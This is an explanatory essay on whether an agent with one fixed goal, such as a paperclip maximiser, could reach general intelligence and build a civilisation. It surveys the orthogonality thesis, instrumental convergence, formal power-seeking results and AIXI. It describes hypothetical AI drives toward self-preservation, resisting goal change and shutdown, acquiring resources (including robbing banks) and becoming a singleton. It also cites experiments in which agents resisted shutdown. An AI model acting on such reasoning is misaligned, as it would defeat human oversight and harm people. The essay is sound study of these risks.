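# Can an agent with one fixed goal become generally intelligent and build a technological civilisation?

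## What it means for an agent to have one fixed goal

In decision theory and AI research, an agent is anything that chooses between actions based on its beliefs about the world. A fixed-goal agent has a final goal, which it pursues for its own sake, that never changes. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what such an agent could achieve. Some think it could master every science and run a planet, because almost any goal gives an agent reasons to want knowledge and machinery. Others think it would fall short of general intelligence, drop its goal as it learned more, or lose out to agents that set their own goals.

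The standard example is the paperclip maximiser. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) imagined a superintelligence whose sole goal is to manufacture as many paperclips as possible. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. This one resists every attempt to alter its goal, and turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. In *Paperclip maximizer*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky defines the goal more exactly, as maximising the number of paperclips multiplied by the seconds that each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. An online encyclopaedia entry, also titled *Paperclip maximizer*, traces the idea to a mailing-list post by Yudkowsky, who later explained that he had meant an AI that arrived at an arbitrary goal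 by itself, against its makers' intentions. The agent could do much the same things whether or not its makers intended the goal.

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the systems theorist Francis Heylighen (2026) doubts that an agent with a single goal could run mines, laboratories and a planet. He reports several critics' complaint that maximising paperclips hardly looks like a sign of intelligence, and he argues that real decisions depend on far too many interacting criteria for any single measure to capture. In *Let's make paperclips!*, by contrast, the computer scientist Venkat Arun suspects that a world committed to paperclips would be a surprisingly rich place, perhaps even with play and art, because it would need enormous quantities of steel, new ways to extract it, interplanetary missions and the energy to power them.

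### Goals, beliefs and expected utility

An instrumental goal, or subgoal, is something an agent pursues because it helps to reach the final goal. For a paperclip maximiser, making steel is a subgoal, and so are surveying for iron ore, mining it and building a railway to carry it. If the agent discovered that aluminium yielded more paperclips for the same energy, it would stop making steel. Bostrom (2012) states in *The Superintelligent Will* that an intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals as it gains information, even while it has reason to prevent changes to its final goal. So only the final goal is fixed, and the agent's beliefs, plans and methods can all change many times.

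Expected utility theory gives a precise version of this. A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines an act's expected utility as a weighted average: multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability, then add up the results. For an act $a$ that could turn out in $n$ different ways, this gives

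$$EU(a) = p_1 u_1 + p_2 u_2 + \dots + p_n u_n$$

Here $p_1$ is the chance that the act leads to the first outcome, $u_1$ is the utility of that outcome, and so on. The agent picks the act with the highest total.

The encyclopedia's example is a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry with free hands has a utility of 10, staying dry while carrying an umbrella 5, and getting wet 0. Taking the umbrella guarantees 5, while leaving it behind is worth $0.6 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 10 = 4$, so the walker takes the umbrella. If the chance of rain drops to 0.4, leaving the umbrella is worth 6, so the walker leaves it at home, even though the utilities haven't changed.

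An agent with a fixed goal has a fixed utility function, which specifies how much better one outcome is than another as well as their order. If the chance of rain is 0.6 again but the utilities change to 8, 4 and 2, the order stays the same, but leaving the umbrella now scores 4.4, against 4 for taking it. An agent whose utilities changed in this way would have a different goal, even though it ranked the outcomes as before.

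"Single" also does not mean "simple". John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 when one utility function is enough to describe an agent. A companion article, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), sets out their four conditions on preferences between gambles:

- The agent can compare any two gambles.
- Its preferences do not run in circles.
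- If it ranks one gamble between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good to it as the one in the middle.
- Mixing the same third gamble into two options, in the same proportion, does not change which of them it prefers.

An agent that meets these conditions chooses as if it were maximising one function. That function can include health, knowledge, friendship and anything else, each with its own weight, so a fixed goal might be very complex. But the theory requires the agent to have a settled answer to every trade-off, which people may not have. The encyclopedia gives the example of an ascetic monk and a happy libertine, where there may be no good answer to whose life contains more good. Bostrom also concedes that humans, with their competing drives and ideals, may have no top goal.

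Heylighen goes much further and concludes that nobody could specify a complete utility function for the real world. Someone buying an ordinary product weighs price, safety, beauty, reliability and more, and even with a list of 24 criteria there would be no precise way to score and weight them. The criteria also interact, so the possible outcomes multiply beyond what any physical computer could evaluate. This seems right for a goal like human welfare, where the criteria are many and mostly unstated. It is less convincing for paperclips, which are comparatively easy to count. There the possibilities multiply when the agent has to predict which of countless plans would yield the most paperclips, and a human manager with the same production target has the same problem.

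Real agents are bounded, meaning they have limited computing power, memory and time, so they cannot get round the problem by computing everything. Jessica Taylor (2024), in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, points out that perfect rationality in a complex environment is computationally intractable, so a claim about fixed goals at ordinary levels of intelligence has to hold for bounded agents if it is to have much bearing on the real world. Yudkowsky's definition of the paperclip maximiser allows for this. The agent always prefers whichever of two actions it expects to lead to more paperclips, provided it has already evaluated the consequences of both, and it need not have evaluated every possible action. Heylighen argues, however, that a mind needs values to pick out the relevant facts, and that an intelligence cut off from values would be overwhelmed by possibilities. The formula above cannot settle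 this objection, because it takes the list of acts and outcomes as given.

### The orthogonality thesis

The debate centres on the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom set out in a 2012 paper. According to the thesis, an agent with almost any degree of intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal. The name comes from geometry, where orthogonal axes are at right angles. Here one axis is intelligence, the other is goals, and possible agents are points across the graph. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, a narrower sense than some of his critics accept.

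He qualifies the thesis in several ways. A very unintelligent system might be unable to have very complex goals, since these take up memory. A system may count as having a goal only if the goal is properly connected to how it makes decisions, which takes processing power. A mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. In a footnote he adds that the thesis is about what is logically possible, and doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy in practice.

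Bostrom finds support in David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher who held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, an agent could learn every fact, including facts about what is good, and still want only paperclips. But Bostrom offers three ways the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong. Beliefs might be able to motivate an agent, but a standing desire might be strong enough to override them. An agent might be highly intelligent without having the beliefs that would motivate it. Or someone might build a powerful system so alien that it has nothing corresponding to human beliefs and desires.

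Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* distinguishes a weak and a strong version of the thesis. The weak version is that for any tractable goal, there is a possible agent that pursues it. The strong version is that such an agent need not be twisted, inefficient or blind to its own nature, because pursuing the goal adds no difficulty beyond working out how to achieve it. To support the strong version, Yudkowsky imagines aliens who offer to pay humanity a fortune for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many, and they would still remember to eat and plan ahead. "How many paperclips would result from this plan?" is a factual question, and its answer is the same for someone who wants the money as for an agent that wants the paperclips. The argument does not extend to goals that nobody could achieve for any payment, such as making the number of apples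 on a table both even and odd.

The alien story is good evidence that the planning problem is soluble. It is weaker evidence for the strong version, since the humans in it keep their ordinary motives and make paperclips as a means to wealth. The dispute is over whether a mind could do equally well with paperclips as its ultimate goal. Another common argument, that the space of possible minds is so vast that some of them must want paperclips, is weaker still. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a longer version of Yudkowsky's article, acknowledges that the same reasoning would imply that some minds believe 2 + 2 = 5, and that a sceptic could expect such minds to be weak or defective.

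In the discussion below that article, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that the only robust argument for the thesis applies to agents with unlimited computing power and doesn't address efficiency. Yudkowsky proposed counting the thesis as true if a paperclip maximiser could be, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources, and about as advanced technologically. Christiano thought 99% confidence was far too high even if the standard were only 50% efficiency, though he would have called that weaker thesis very likely. He also estimated that if two projects race for control of the world and their productivity varies randomly by a factor of about two, a project with a 5% disadvantage has roughly a 48% chance of being the more productive. The disadvantage would matter more in a longer race or against more rivals.

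### Three questions that the debate runs together

Much of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions. One is whether an agent could be both highly capable and devoted to a single arbitrary goal. Another is whether it would keep that goal as it grew more capable. A third is whether such an agent would arise in practice, or win against other kinds of agents.

Bostrom's phrase "could in principle" makes this confusion easy. Taylor notes that it may mean only that an agent with a given pairing exists in the mathematical sense, while some pairings are far more natural and likely than others. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a habit of moving from claiming that strange pairings are possible to claiming that they are likely, and then that an agent's intelligence is no evidence about its goals. One of its examples is Stuart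 Armstrong's *General purpose intelligence*, which defends the thesis and moves from saying that such agents can exist to saying that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on final goals. The post also reports two small polls on what the thesis implies. In one, 14 of 16 people chose the option that intelligence and goals have no relationship or only an extremely weak one. In a differently worded version, 10 of 13 chose theoretical possibility, though an early comment may have swayed them. The post's main point, that showing something is possible gives almost no information about how probable it is, does not depend on these tiny samples.

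More careful writers state the orthogonality thesis modestly. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), for example, says only that great skill at means-ends reasoning does not guarantee that a system will have any particular final goal, including human welfare.

Yudkowsky's strong version of the thesis also covers whether the goal would last. The only difficulty he attributes to the goal itself is that of finding outward actions that achieve it. He therefore accepts that it would count against the thesis if it were unusually hard for an agent to ensure that it kept wanting paperclips, or to design a successor that wanted them.

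*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) grants that a genius paperclip maximiser is possible, but denies that it would keep such a thin goal through long reflection or beat rivals that value intelligence for its own sake. The crux, according to the essay, is the objection that the agent might need to win only once, if winning made it a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy. A world government or a machine could be one.

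A "no" to the question of possibility would settle the other two questions, but a "yes" would leave them open. Answering those two does not simply settle whether such an agent is possible. An agent that pursued paperclips for ten thousand years and then lost interest would still have had time to industrialise a planet. And if nobody ever builds such an agent, that is not evidence about what it could have done.

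### What a technological civilisation demands

Arun's paperclip world is a useful guide to the work involved, because every part of it serves an end that nobody would call lofty. The main requirements are these:

- Science, including research whose use is invisible at the start. People studied magnets and electric currents long before anyone could build a practical motor.
- Engineering, which has to turn knowledge into machines that work reliably under conflicting limits of cost, strength and safety.
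- Energy on a scale that grows with everything else, along with the means to capture, store and move it.
- Logistics: the right materials at the right place and time, across a vast number of sites, each with its own breakdowns and shortages.
- Coordination over generations, whether the generations are human children, copies of a program or redesigned successors.

Bostrom's 2003 list of technologies that a superintelligence would probably develop includes self-reproducing interstellar probes and ways to eliminate ageing.

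A brilliant planner working alone might have the science and the engineering and still fail at coordination. In Bostrom's account, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as preventing arms races. But a singleton could contain a great variety of agents with goals of their own, as a liberal democracy does, so a planet could serve one final goal without every worker sharing it.

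Arun asks who would enforce the goal in that case. With no central authority, a machine that spent slightly more energy on copying itself and slightly less on making paperclips would leave more descendants, and paperclip-making could nearly disappear. Under a central controller, the civilisation would be more like a body, whose cells mostly work for the whole. Some machines would still go rogue, much as some cells turn cancerous, and the controller would have reason to leave them alone if removing them would set the goal back more than tolerating them.

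## How one goal leads to knowledge, technology and resources

If a paperclip maximiser works on science, energy or transport, which its goal doesn't mention, it does so because it has planned backwards from paperclips. Paperclips need steel, and steel needs ore and a furnace. Finding the ore takes geology, and getting more usable steel out of each tonne takes metallurgy, which rests on chemistry and physics. The furnace needs fuel or electricity. With a hundred furnaces, the agent needs computers to work out what should go where and when. Other agents own the land, sell the coal and may object to its plans, so it also needs to know what they want and are likely to do.

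The agent compares what a plan requires with what it already has. Anything missing becomes a new subgoal, which it plans for in the same way. The chain of subgoals stops at things the agent can already do. It may also stop at something the agent never works out, since an agent can have a reason to learn metallurgy and still be unable to learn it.

In *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, Fourie (2025) connects this kind of reasoning to Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity. Something is hypothetically necessary if a given end cannot come about without it. Metal, for example, is necessary if paperclips are to exist in vast numbers. In Fourie's account, what an end makes necessary also depends on how long the agent pursues it and in what surroundings. The same paperclip maximiser would not need a furnace, for instance, if it had only one afternoon to work and a warehouse full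 of wire.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue the same subgoals. If this is true, agents with many goals other than making paperclips would also have reasons to do most of the work described above.

### Omohundro's chess robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that advanced AI systems would show the same few "drives" even if their goals looked harmless. He used the word to mean a tendency that a system will have unless something explicitly counteracts it. Bostrom thinks the word is misleading because it suggests an inner urge. Most people have good reasons to file a tax return, for example, but we would not normally say they have a drive to do so.

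In *AGI-08 Talk*, a lecture transcript, Omohundro (2009) considers a robot whose only goal is to play and win chess. He first argues that the robot has a strong reason to rewrite its own software, because a better search algorithm takes effort once and helps in every later game. But a careless change could hurt its play for just as long, so the robot needs a detailed model of how it works before it rewrites anything.

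The agent also has a reason to make its preferences consistent. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, burning fuel and never ending up better off. Competitors profit from such flaws, so markets and natural selection tend to remove the ones that somebody is currently exploiting. Omohundro expects a self-improving AI to also remove flaws that nobody has exploited yet, provided that this doesn't take too many resources. Bostrom is less sure that it would. An agent that never meets a clever bookmaker, or that refuses to bet, loses little by having some incoherent beliefs, and it saves the effort of correcting them. On either view, the agent becomes more rational only as far as the benefits outweigh the effort.

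A robot built to win at chess has reasons to protect itself and acquire resources. It can't win if someone unplugs it, and almost any goal is easier to achieve with more space, time, matter and usable energy. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) argues that such a robot could use computing power, and money for chess books and tutors. The search for more resources would also lead it to explore, and since most resources are in space, it has a reason to go there, preferably before anyone else. It also has a reason to find new ways of using what it already has, such as solar and fusion energy. It would even have a reason to break into computers and rob banks, because nothing in its utility function counts against doing so.

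How should such an agent divide its effort? Omohundro answers with what he calls the resource balance principle. If the agent gives an amount $r_1$ to one use, $r_2$ to another and so on, the best division is one where a little more would add the same expected utility anywhere:

$$\frac{\partial EU}{\partial r_1} = \frac{\partial EU}{\partial r_2} = \dots = \frac{\partial EU}{\partial r_n}$$

Suppose another hour spent on alloys would add ten clips, and another hour on freight timetables only four. The agent moves hours from timetables to alloys until an extra hour on either would add the same number. Omohundro applies this rule to memory, sense organs and even the effort an agent puts into mathematical theorems. The rule helps to explain why an agent with a narrow goal can end up working in many fields. Gains in any one field tend to shrink as the agent works through the easy improvements,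 so it gains more by turning to fields it has neglected. The agent has to estimate these gains, though, which is much harder for mathematics than for freight.

### Bostrom's list and its conditions

Bostrom gives a similar list of subgoals that many agents would share: self-preservation, keeping the final goal unchanged, cognitive enhancement, technological perfection and resource acquisition. He attaches conditions to each.

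An agent can usually do more for a future goal if it continues to exist. But a program that can copy itself need not preserve any particular body or machine. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reviews experiments in which present-day AI agents resisted shutdown in scenarios that researchers had designed to provoke such behaviour.

Better thinking improves decisions, but an agent with reliable expert advisers may have little need to know things itself. Bostrom cites the sea squirt as an animal that gives up intelligence. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself there for life and digests part of its brain.

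He uses "technological perfection" to mean finding more efficient ways to turn given inputs into outputs that the agent values. A technology's benefits have to outweigh the effort and resources needed to obtain it, learn to use it and fit it in with everything else. The benefits also depend on whose goals are considered. Handloom weavers may have had good reasons to oppose mechanical looms, which made textile production more efficient but made the weavers' skills obsolete. A paperclip maximiser would have no reason to perfect the violin unless violins helped it make more paperclips.

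Bostrom's case for expansion is strongest for a singleton, since it has no serious rivals. He expects it to develop von Neumann probes, spacecraft that repair and copy themselves. The agent has to launch only one working probe, which then makes more from whatever material it finds. Reaching further resources eventually takes so little effort that even a slight benefit justifies it. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use the rest of the galaxy to build computers that work out how best to run the planet, and rings of defences to protect it.

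A singleton might also leave a technology undeveloped, and Bostrom gives several reasons why:

- It foresees no use for the technology.
- Development would cost more than the technology would ever repay, which is more likely if the agent gives little weight to the future.
- Its final goal rules out that line of research.
- It doubts its own stability, and the technology would help rebels or make a collapse more destructive.
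- It has bound itself by a commitment not to develop the technology, and the commitment still holds after it has become inconvenient.

It would also have no arms races to run, which removes one of the motives that humans have had for inventing things.

The argument that probes take few resources to build applies to an agent that already has advanced technology. Bostrom accepts that agents without it may often gain less from expansion than they put in, and that equally powerful rivals may already have taken everything within an agent's reach. A paperclip maximiser with the technology of the first ironworks therefore needs another reason to start developing more advanced technology.

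### What research is worth to an agent without curiosity

One such reason comes from the value of information. In formal models this is the expected value of the best decision made with the information, minus the expected value of the best decision made without it. Suppose a factory has a process that makes 1,000 clips a day. Someone proposes a new process, which would make 3,000 a day with probability 0.1 and only 500 otherwise. Switching without a test would give an expected output of $0.1 \times 3000 + 0.9 \times 500 = 750$, so the agent would keep the old process. If it can test first, it switches only when the test succeeds:

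$$0.1 \times 3000 + 0.9 \times 1000 = 1200$$

The test is worth 200 clips a day to an agent with no interest in how anything works.

Whether the agent should run the test depends on how many clips it would lose by doing so and how long it expects to use the answer. If the factory has to close for ten days, the agent loses 10,000 clips and needs another 50 days, on average, to make them up. An agent with a month left to run shouldn't run the test. One that expects to run the factory for a century can expect to gain about 7.3 million clips, so it could justify giving up a very large number of clips to build a laboratory.

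A test can also be too unreliable to be worth running. The new process beats the old one on average only if its chance of success is above 0.2. Suppose the test gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether the process is good or bad. A favourable result then raises the chance of success from 0.1 to about 0.31, which is enough to switch, and the test is worth 70 clips a day. If the test is right only two-thirds of the time, a favourable result raises the chance to about 0.18, so the agent would keep the old process whatever the result, and the test is worth nothing. A perfect test would be worth 200 clips a day, 130 more than the 80% test, so the agent has a reason to improve its measuring instruments as well as its furnaces.

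Research is also worth less when the agent is already fairly sure. If the new process had a 0.9 chance of success, the agent would adopt it anyway, and a perfect test would add only 50 clips a day. The test is worth the most, 400 clips a day, when the chance is 0.2 and the two processes are equally good on average. If the new process could never make more than 900 clips a day, the test would be worthless because no result would change the decision.

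In these models, free information can never make an agent worse off, because the agent can always ignore it. Bostrom warns that this assumes, among other things, that other agents cannot see into its mind. The philosopher Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* describes a case in which an agent that loves paperclips gives some up to avoid learning something. Someone who can analyse the agent's program has predicted whether it will hand over one clip tomorrow. If the prediction was yes, that person has already given the agent 100 clips. The agent can avoid hearing the prediction by giving up 90 clips.

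The agent in this example judges an act by how good the news of it would be. Once it has heard the prediction, it will keep its last clip, because handing it over would only leave it with one fewer. An accurate predictor will have foreseen this and given it nothing. If the agent hasn't heard the prediction, handing over the clip is good news, since this suggests that the 100 clips are there. So it gives up 90 clips to stay ignorant, later hands over 1, and ends up with 9 instead of none. An agent that could commit to the best overall plan would refuse to give up the 90, hand over the single clip and finish with 99. The problem arises because the agent is predictable to someone who rewards or punishes predictable behaviour. Studying iron ore doesn't involve anyone like that, so metallurgy is still worth learning.

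A more serious limit is that the agent cannot easily list the possible results of research that nobody yet knows how to use, so the calculation is much harder for such research than for a new furnace.

### Goals that call for little

Bostrom observes that even an agent with an easily satisfied goal, such as making exactly 32 paperclips, might acquire resources without limit. After making the clips, it could recount them in case it had made a mistake, then check the count, then build better equipment to verify those checks. Each round adds less expected utility than the one before, but the agent continues as long as no other action would add more.

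This depends on the goal having no penalty for checking. Suppose the agent puts the chance of a mistake at one in a thousand, and each recount makes a remaining mistake a thousand times less likely. If the penalty for each recount is a hundred-thousandth of the value of achieving the goal, only the first recount is worthwhile. An agent with almost any such penalty built into its goal would therefore count again and stop. Without one, it could go on to build an enormous industry to keep checking that it has 32 paperclips.

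Impatience has a similar effect. Suppose an agent values a clip 1% less for each year it has to wait. A research programme that takes a century to produce results must then yield about 2.7 clips for every clip given up now. If the agent values a clip 10% less for each year, the programme must yield about 38,000, and the agent will rarely start anything slow. A moderately impatient agent need not lose interest in expanding over time, though. Bostrom points out that discounting shrinks the present value of the resources used by a launch in the distant future by the same factor as its benefits, so a type of project that was worth starting once will be worth starting again.

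Some other goals are best served by doing little from the outset. Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Pursuing better cognition or advanced technology would only delay the delivery. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* adds two goals that directly limit an agent's growth, using as few resources as possible and being as unintelligent as possible.

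These examples show that some goals would not lead an agent to build anything like a steelworks, but they don't show whether such goals are typical. Several authors have tried to settle that question with formal models.

### What the formal results prove

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model the universe as a set of regions. The agent scores each region by its final state alone and adds up the scores. Resources let the agent take actions it otherwise couldn't. Technology counts as a resource because it lets the agent turn some materials into others, and space travel lets the agent act in regions where it could do nothing before.

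Their key idea is a "cheap lunch", a course of action that borrows resources, returns them all and yields something extra. Their example is solar panels, which take energy to make but later generate more than that. Suppose an agent's plan leaves some region alone, and the agent doesn't care what happens there. Adding a cheap lunch in that region, using only spare resources, can never make the plan worse, and it makes the plan better if the extra resources let the agent do something better elsewhere. So the agent will tend to exploit the region unless its goal gives it a reason not to. It will also trade with others, but only as long as trade brings in more than taking their resources would.

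Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their theorems will look trivial to anyone already convinced by Omohundro. Their model also counts only the final state, so delay makes no difference to the agent, and the model cannot represent a goal such as fetching milk quickly.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) criticises a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021). Turner and colleagues modelled an agent that moves between a limited number of states and collects a reward in each. They proved that if the futures open from state A include a relabelled copy of those open from state B, then A is the more powerful position under at least as many rearrangements of the rewards as B is. Shutdown has only one future, so most rearrangements favour avoiding it.

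Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of linked states that the agent can enter but never leave, and in which it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most shufflings favour entering it. Either most agents would enter, or counting states is a poor guide to what agents do, because a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much alike. The second answer seems right, since a million ways to count sheep are of no use to an agent that wants steel. Extra options matter only if they make a difference to the goal.

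Thorstad and Gallow also distinguish between whether something would help an agent reach its goal and whether the agent is likely to pursue it, which Bostrom's definition combines. Thorstad could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful but won't try to earn it, because that would take a long time and probably fail. The bank example applies less to a paperclip maximiser, which has no other values to stop it, but Gallow's example applies to every agent, because time and materials used on one project aren't available for another.

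Gallow then asks what an agent would do if its desires were random. He gives every possible course of events a number for how strongly the agent desires it. The numbers are drawn independently, with the same average and with high and low values equally likely. For any two acts, such an agent is as likely to prefer the first as the second. If it has $n$ acts to choose from, it has at least a $1/2^{n-1}$ chance of choosing any given one, which means at least 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four.

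If the values an agent gives to outcomes are drawn at random from the same bell curve, the agent is biased towards acts that leave less to chance. The value of a risky act is an average over many possible outcomes, and averages of random numbers tend to fall near the middle. The value of a predictable act varies more, so it is more often the highest. The agent is also biased towards acts that allow more choices later. Suppose it sees ten prizes, one per day, and the game ends when it takes one. If all ten values come from the same distribution, the first prize has only a 10% chance of being the best, so the agent will usually wait. In many simple cases, the agent is also biased towards keeping its current desires.

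But Gallow finds no general bias towards technology, cognitive enhancement or resources. The preference for predictable acts may even discourage research, because the results of research are hard to foresee. The preference for more choices can also lead an agent to risk its survival. For example, if an agent gets another choice each time it survives a round of Russian roulette, most of its available plans involve playing.

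*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* reaches a more favourable result. It defines an agent's power by the range of lotteries the agent can bring about, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the final outcomes. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with a randomly generated utility function is more likely to choose it. If the larger range extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose that position. Survival roughly fits this pattern, since a surviving agent can still choose to do nothing. So do free information, which the agent can ignore, and all-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing power.

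Most real choices are less clear-cut, because they open some possibilities and close others. The paper proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what such agents will tend to choose. For example, an agent might face four possible outcomes. In one position it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In another it can raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that wants only to avoid one outcome does best in the first position, with an expected utility of 1 against 5/6. An agent that wants only one outcome does best in the second, with 1/2 against 1/3. Which position is more powerful therefore depends on the agent's goal. The result matters less for an agent that could gain nearly absolute power, which would suit almost any goal, and more for an agent with many rivals.

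The two papers disagree largely because they allow goals to be about different things. Gallow's random agent can care about how it reaches an outcome as well as the outcome itself. It might dislike interrupting its calculation of pi to go mining, even if the mining would let it calculate more digits in the end. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, utility depends only on the final outcome, so the agent has no preference between two ways of reaching the same one.

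A paperclip maximiser is much closer to the second kind. It ranks all possible futures on one scale, and having more steel usually helps it reach a higher-ranked future. Random desires of Gallow's sort have no common scale, so an agent with such desires might strongly prefer a future with a billion clips and strongly dislike the same future with one more clip. A bounded agent could hardly store such a goal, because it would need a separate number for every possible future. Any goal it could store would have to be more compact, and would probably be more like counting something.

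Gallow's results weaken the claim that almost any conceivable goal leads to technology and resources. But an agent with a single goal could have reason to build a civilisation as long as some goals provide one, even if most do not. For example, a paperclip maximiser would need steel.

### Which goals build a civilisation

For a goal to lead an agent to knowledge, technology and resources, either more of something must always help or the target must be very hard to reach. The agent must also care enough about the distant future to invest in it. Working must serve the goal better than waiting, and the goal must not heavily penalise using resources.

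| Final goal | Do further resources help? | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| As many paperclips as possible, for as long as possible | Always | Mining, energy, computing and space travel |
| As many digits of pi as possible | Always | Computers, with the matter and energy to run them |
| The security of one small region | Less and less, but always a little | Expansion if it is cheap enough |
| Reshaping the Earth into a tetrahedron | Until the work is done | Engineering on a planetary scale, then maintenance |
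| Exactly 32 paperclips | Only for checking | A workshop, or endless checking if checks are free |
| A quart of milk as soon as possible | Hardly at all | A trip to the shop |
| Using as few resources as possible | No, they do harm | As little activity as possible |

A limited goal can still demand a great deal. The tetrahedron, one of Gallow's examples of a strange desire, has a definite end point, but reaching it would require knowledge of physics, enormous amounts of energy and machinery far beyond anything that exists. Such a goal could produce a technological civilisation as surely as the goal of making paperclips would, though the agent would have much less reason to keep improving its technology once it had finished.

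How much an agent has to discover for itself also depends on where it starts. A paperclip maximiser that started in a modern economy could buy steel and hire metallurgists, so it might have little reason to do its own science for some time. On an empty planet, it would have to work out how to smelt iron before it could make any steel paperclips.

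## Formal models of an agent that is capable and has a fixed goal

An agent that starts on an empty planet has to learn how the world works while it pursues its goal. The best-known mathematical model of such an agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI has a fixed goal and unlimited computing power. Nobody could build it, but it specifies precisely what a fixed-goal agent could do without computing limits.

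### AIXI

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes an agent and an environment that take turns. The agent acts, and the environment sends back an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The agent doesn't know in advance what kind of environment it is in or what earns reward there. Its only goal is to collect as much reward as possible over its lifetime.

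AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate. It treats each one as a hypothesis about the environment it is in, with a starting weight of $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the hypothesis. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple hypotheses start with much more weight than complicated ones. Shane Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, explain the idea with a question from an intelligence test: what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8? Nearly everyone answers 10, but the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also produces those four numbers, and its fifth is 58. People prefer 10 because "add two each time" is simpler.

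The weights change as evidence comes in. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which someone tosses two coins each round and the agent earns a reward for correctly guessing the number of heads. Suppose one hypothesis is that the coins are fair, and another is that each lands heads 90% of the time. The second takes five more bits to write down, so the odds start at 32 to 1 in favour of fair coins, and the agent guesses one head, the most likely result with fair coins. Two heads come up 25% of the time with fair coins and 81% of the time with the biased ones, so each round with two heads shifts the odds towards the biased coins by a factor of 3.24. After three such rounds in a row, the biased coins are slightly ahead, by about 34 to 32, and the agent switches to guessing two heads.

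AIXI does this for all its hypotheses at once. Its overall prediction is

$$\xi(e \mid a) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, \nu(e \mid a)$$

Here $a$ is a sequence of actions, $e$ is a sequence of observations and rewards that might follow, and $\nu(e \mid a)$ is the probability of $e$ given $a$ if $\nu$ is the true environment. AIXI chooses an action by working backwards from the end of its lifetime. It finds the best final action for every situation it could be in at that point, then the best action before that, and so on back to the present.

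AIXI explores even though it has no built-in curiosity. As Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI*, it tries something unfamiliar when what it learns is likely to bring more reward later, and it stops exploring once it is certain enough. The factory in the previous section had the same reason to test a new process.

Legg and Hutter say that AIXI is, in a sense, a fixed-goal agent, since its goal is always to get more reward. They compare it to an animal that works for treats. A trainer can get the animal to do many different things for the same treat. In the same way, AIXI might spend one century on chess and the next on metallurgy while its ultimate goal stays the same.

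AIXI's goal is reward, so if someone rewarded it for each paperclip, it would make paperclips only while that was the best way to get reward. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, note that it would arguably seek power even at its makers' expense, whatever they chose to reward. They therefore replace the reward with a utility function, and prove that a best policy exists for any continuous utility function. Continuity roughly means that events far enough in the future make almost no difference to total utility. A count of paperclips meets this condition if the agent discounts later paperclips steeply enough.

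Some other goals have no best policy. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, an agent can collect a single reward at any step $t$, and the reward is $1 - 1/t$. Collecting at step 10 earns 0.9, and collecting at step 100 earns 0.99. The agent can always earn more by waiting one more step, but if it waits forever it gets nothing. A paperclip maximiser with an endless future could have the same problem if using its steel to build new factories always led to more clips eventually than making clips now.

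The utility functions in this theory also score the agent's history of actions and observations. So the agent has to judge the number of paperclips from its sensor readings, and someone would have to specify how.

AIXI is impossible to run because no program can compute $K$ in every case. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proves that even a procedure that kept improving its answer forever would not always settle on AIXI's choice. The same paper shows that such a procedure exists for an agent that comes within any chosen margin of the best expected reward. Hutter also designed AIXItl, a version that does at least as well as any agent whose program is at most $l$ bits long and takes at most time $t$ per step. Each step takes AIXItl time of the order of $t \cdot 2^l$. If $l$ is 100 bits, about as much as a dozen characters of text, and $t$ is one second, each step takes around $10^{30}$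 seconds, or trillions of times the age of the universe.

Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which does not explain how to build a modern engine. AIXI is good evidence that a fixed goal and very general learning are compatible in principle, but much weaker evidence about bounded agents.
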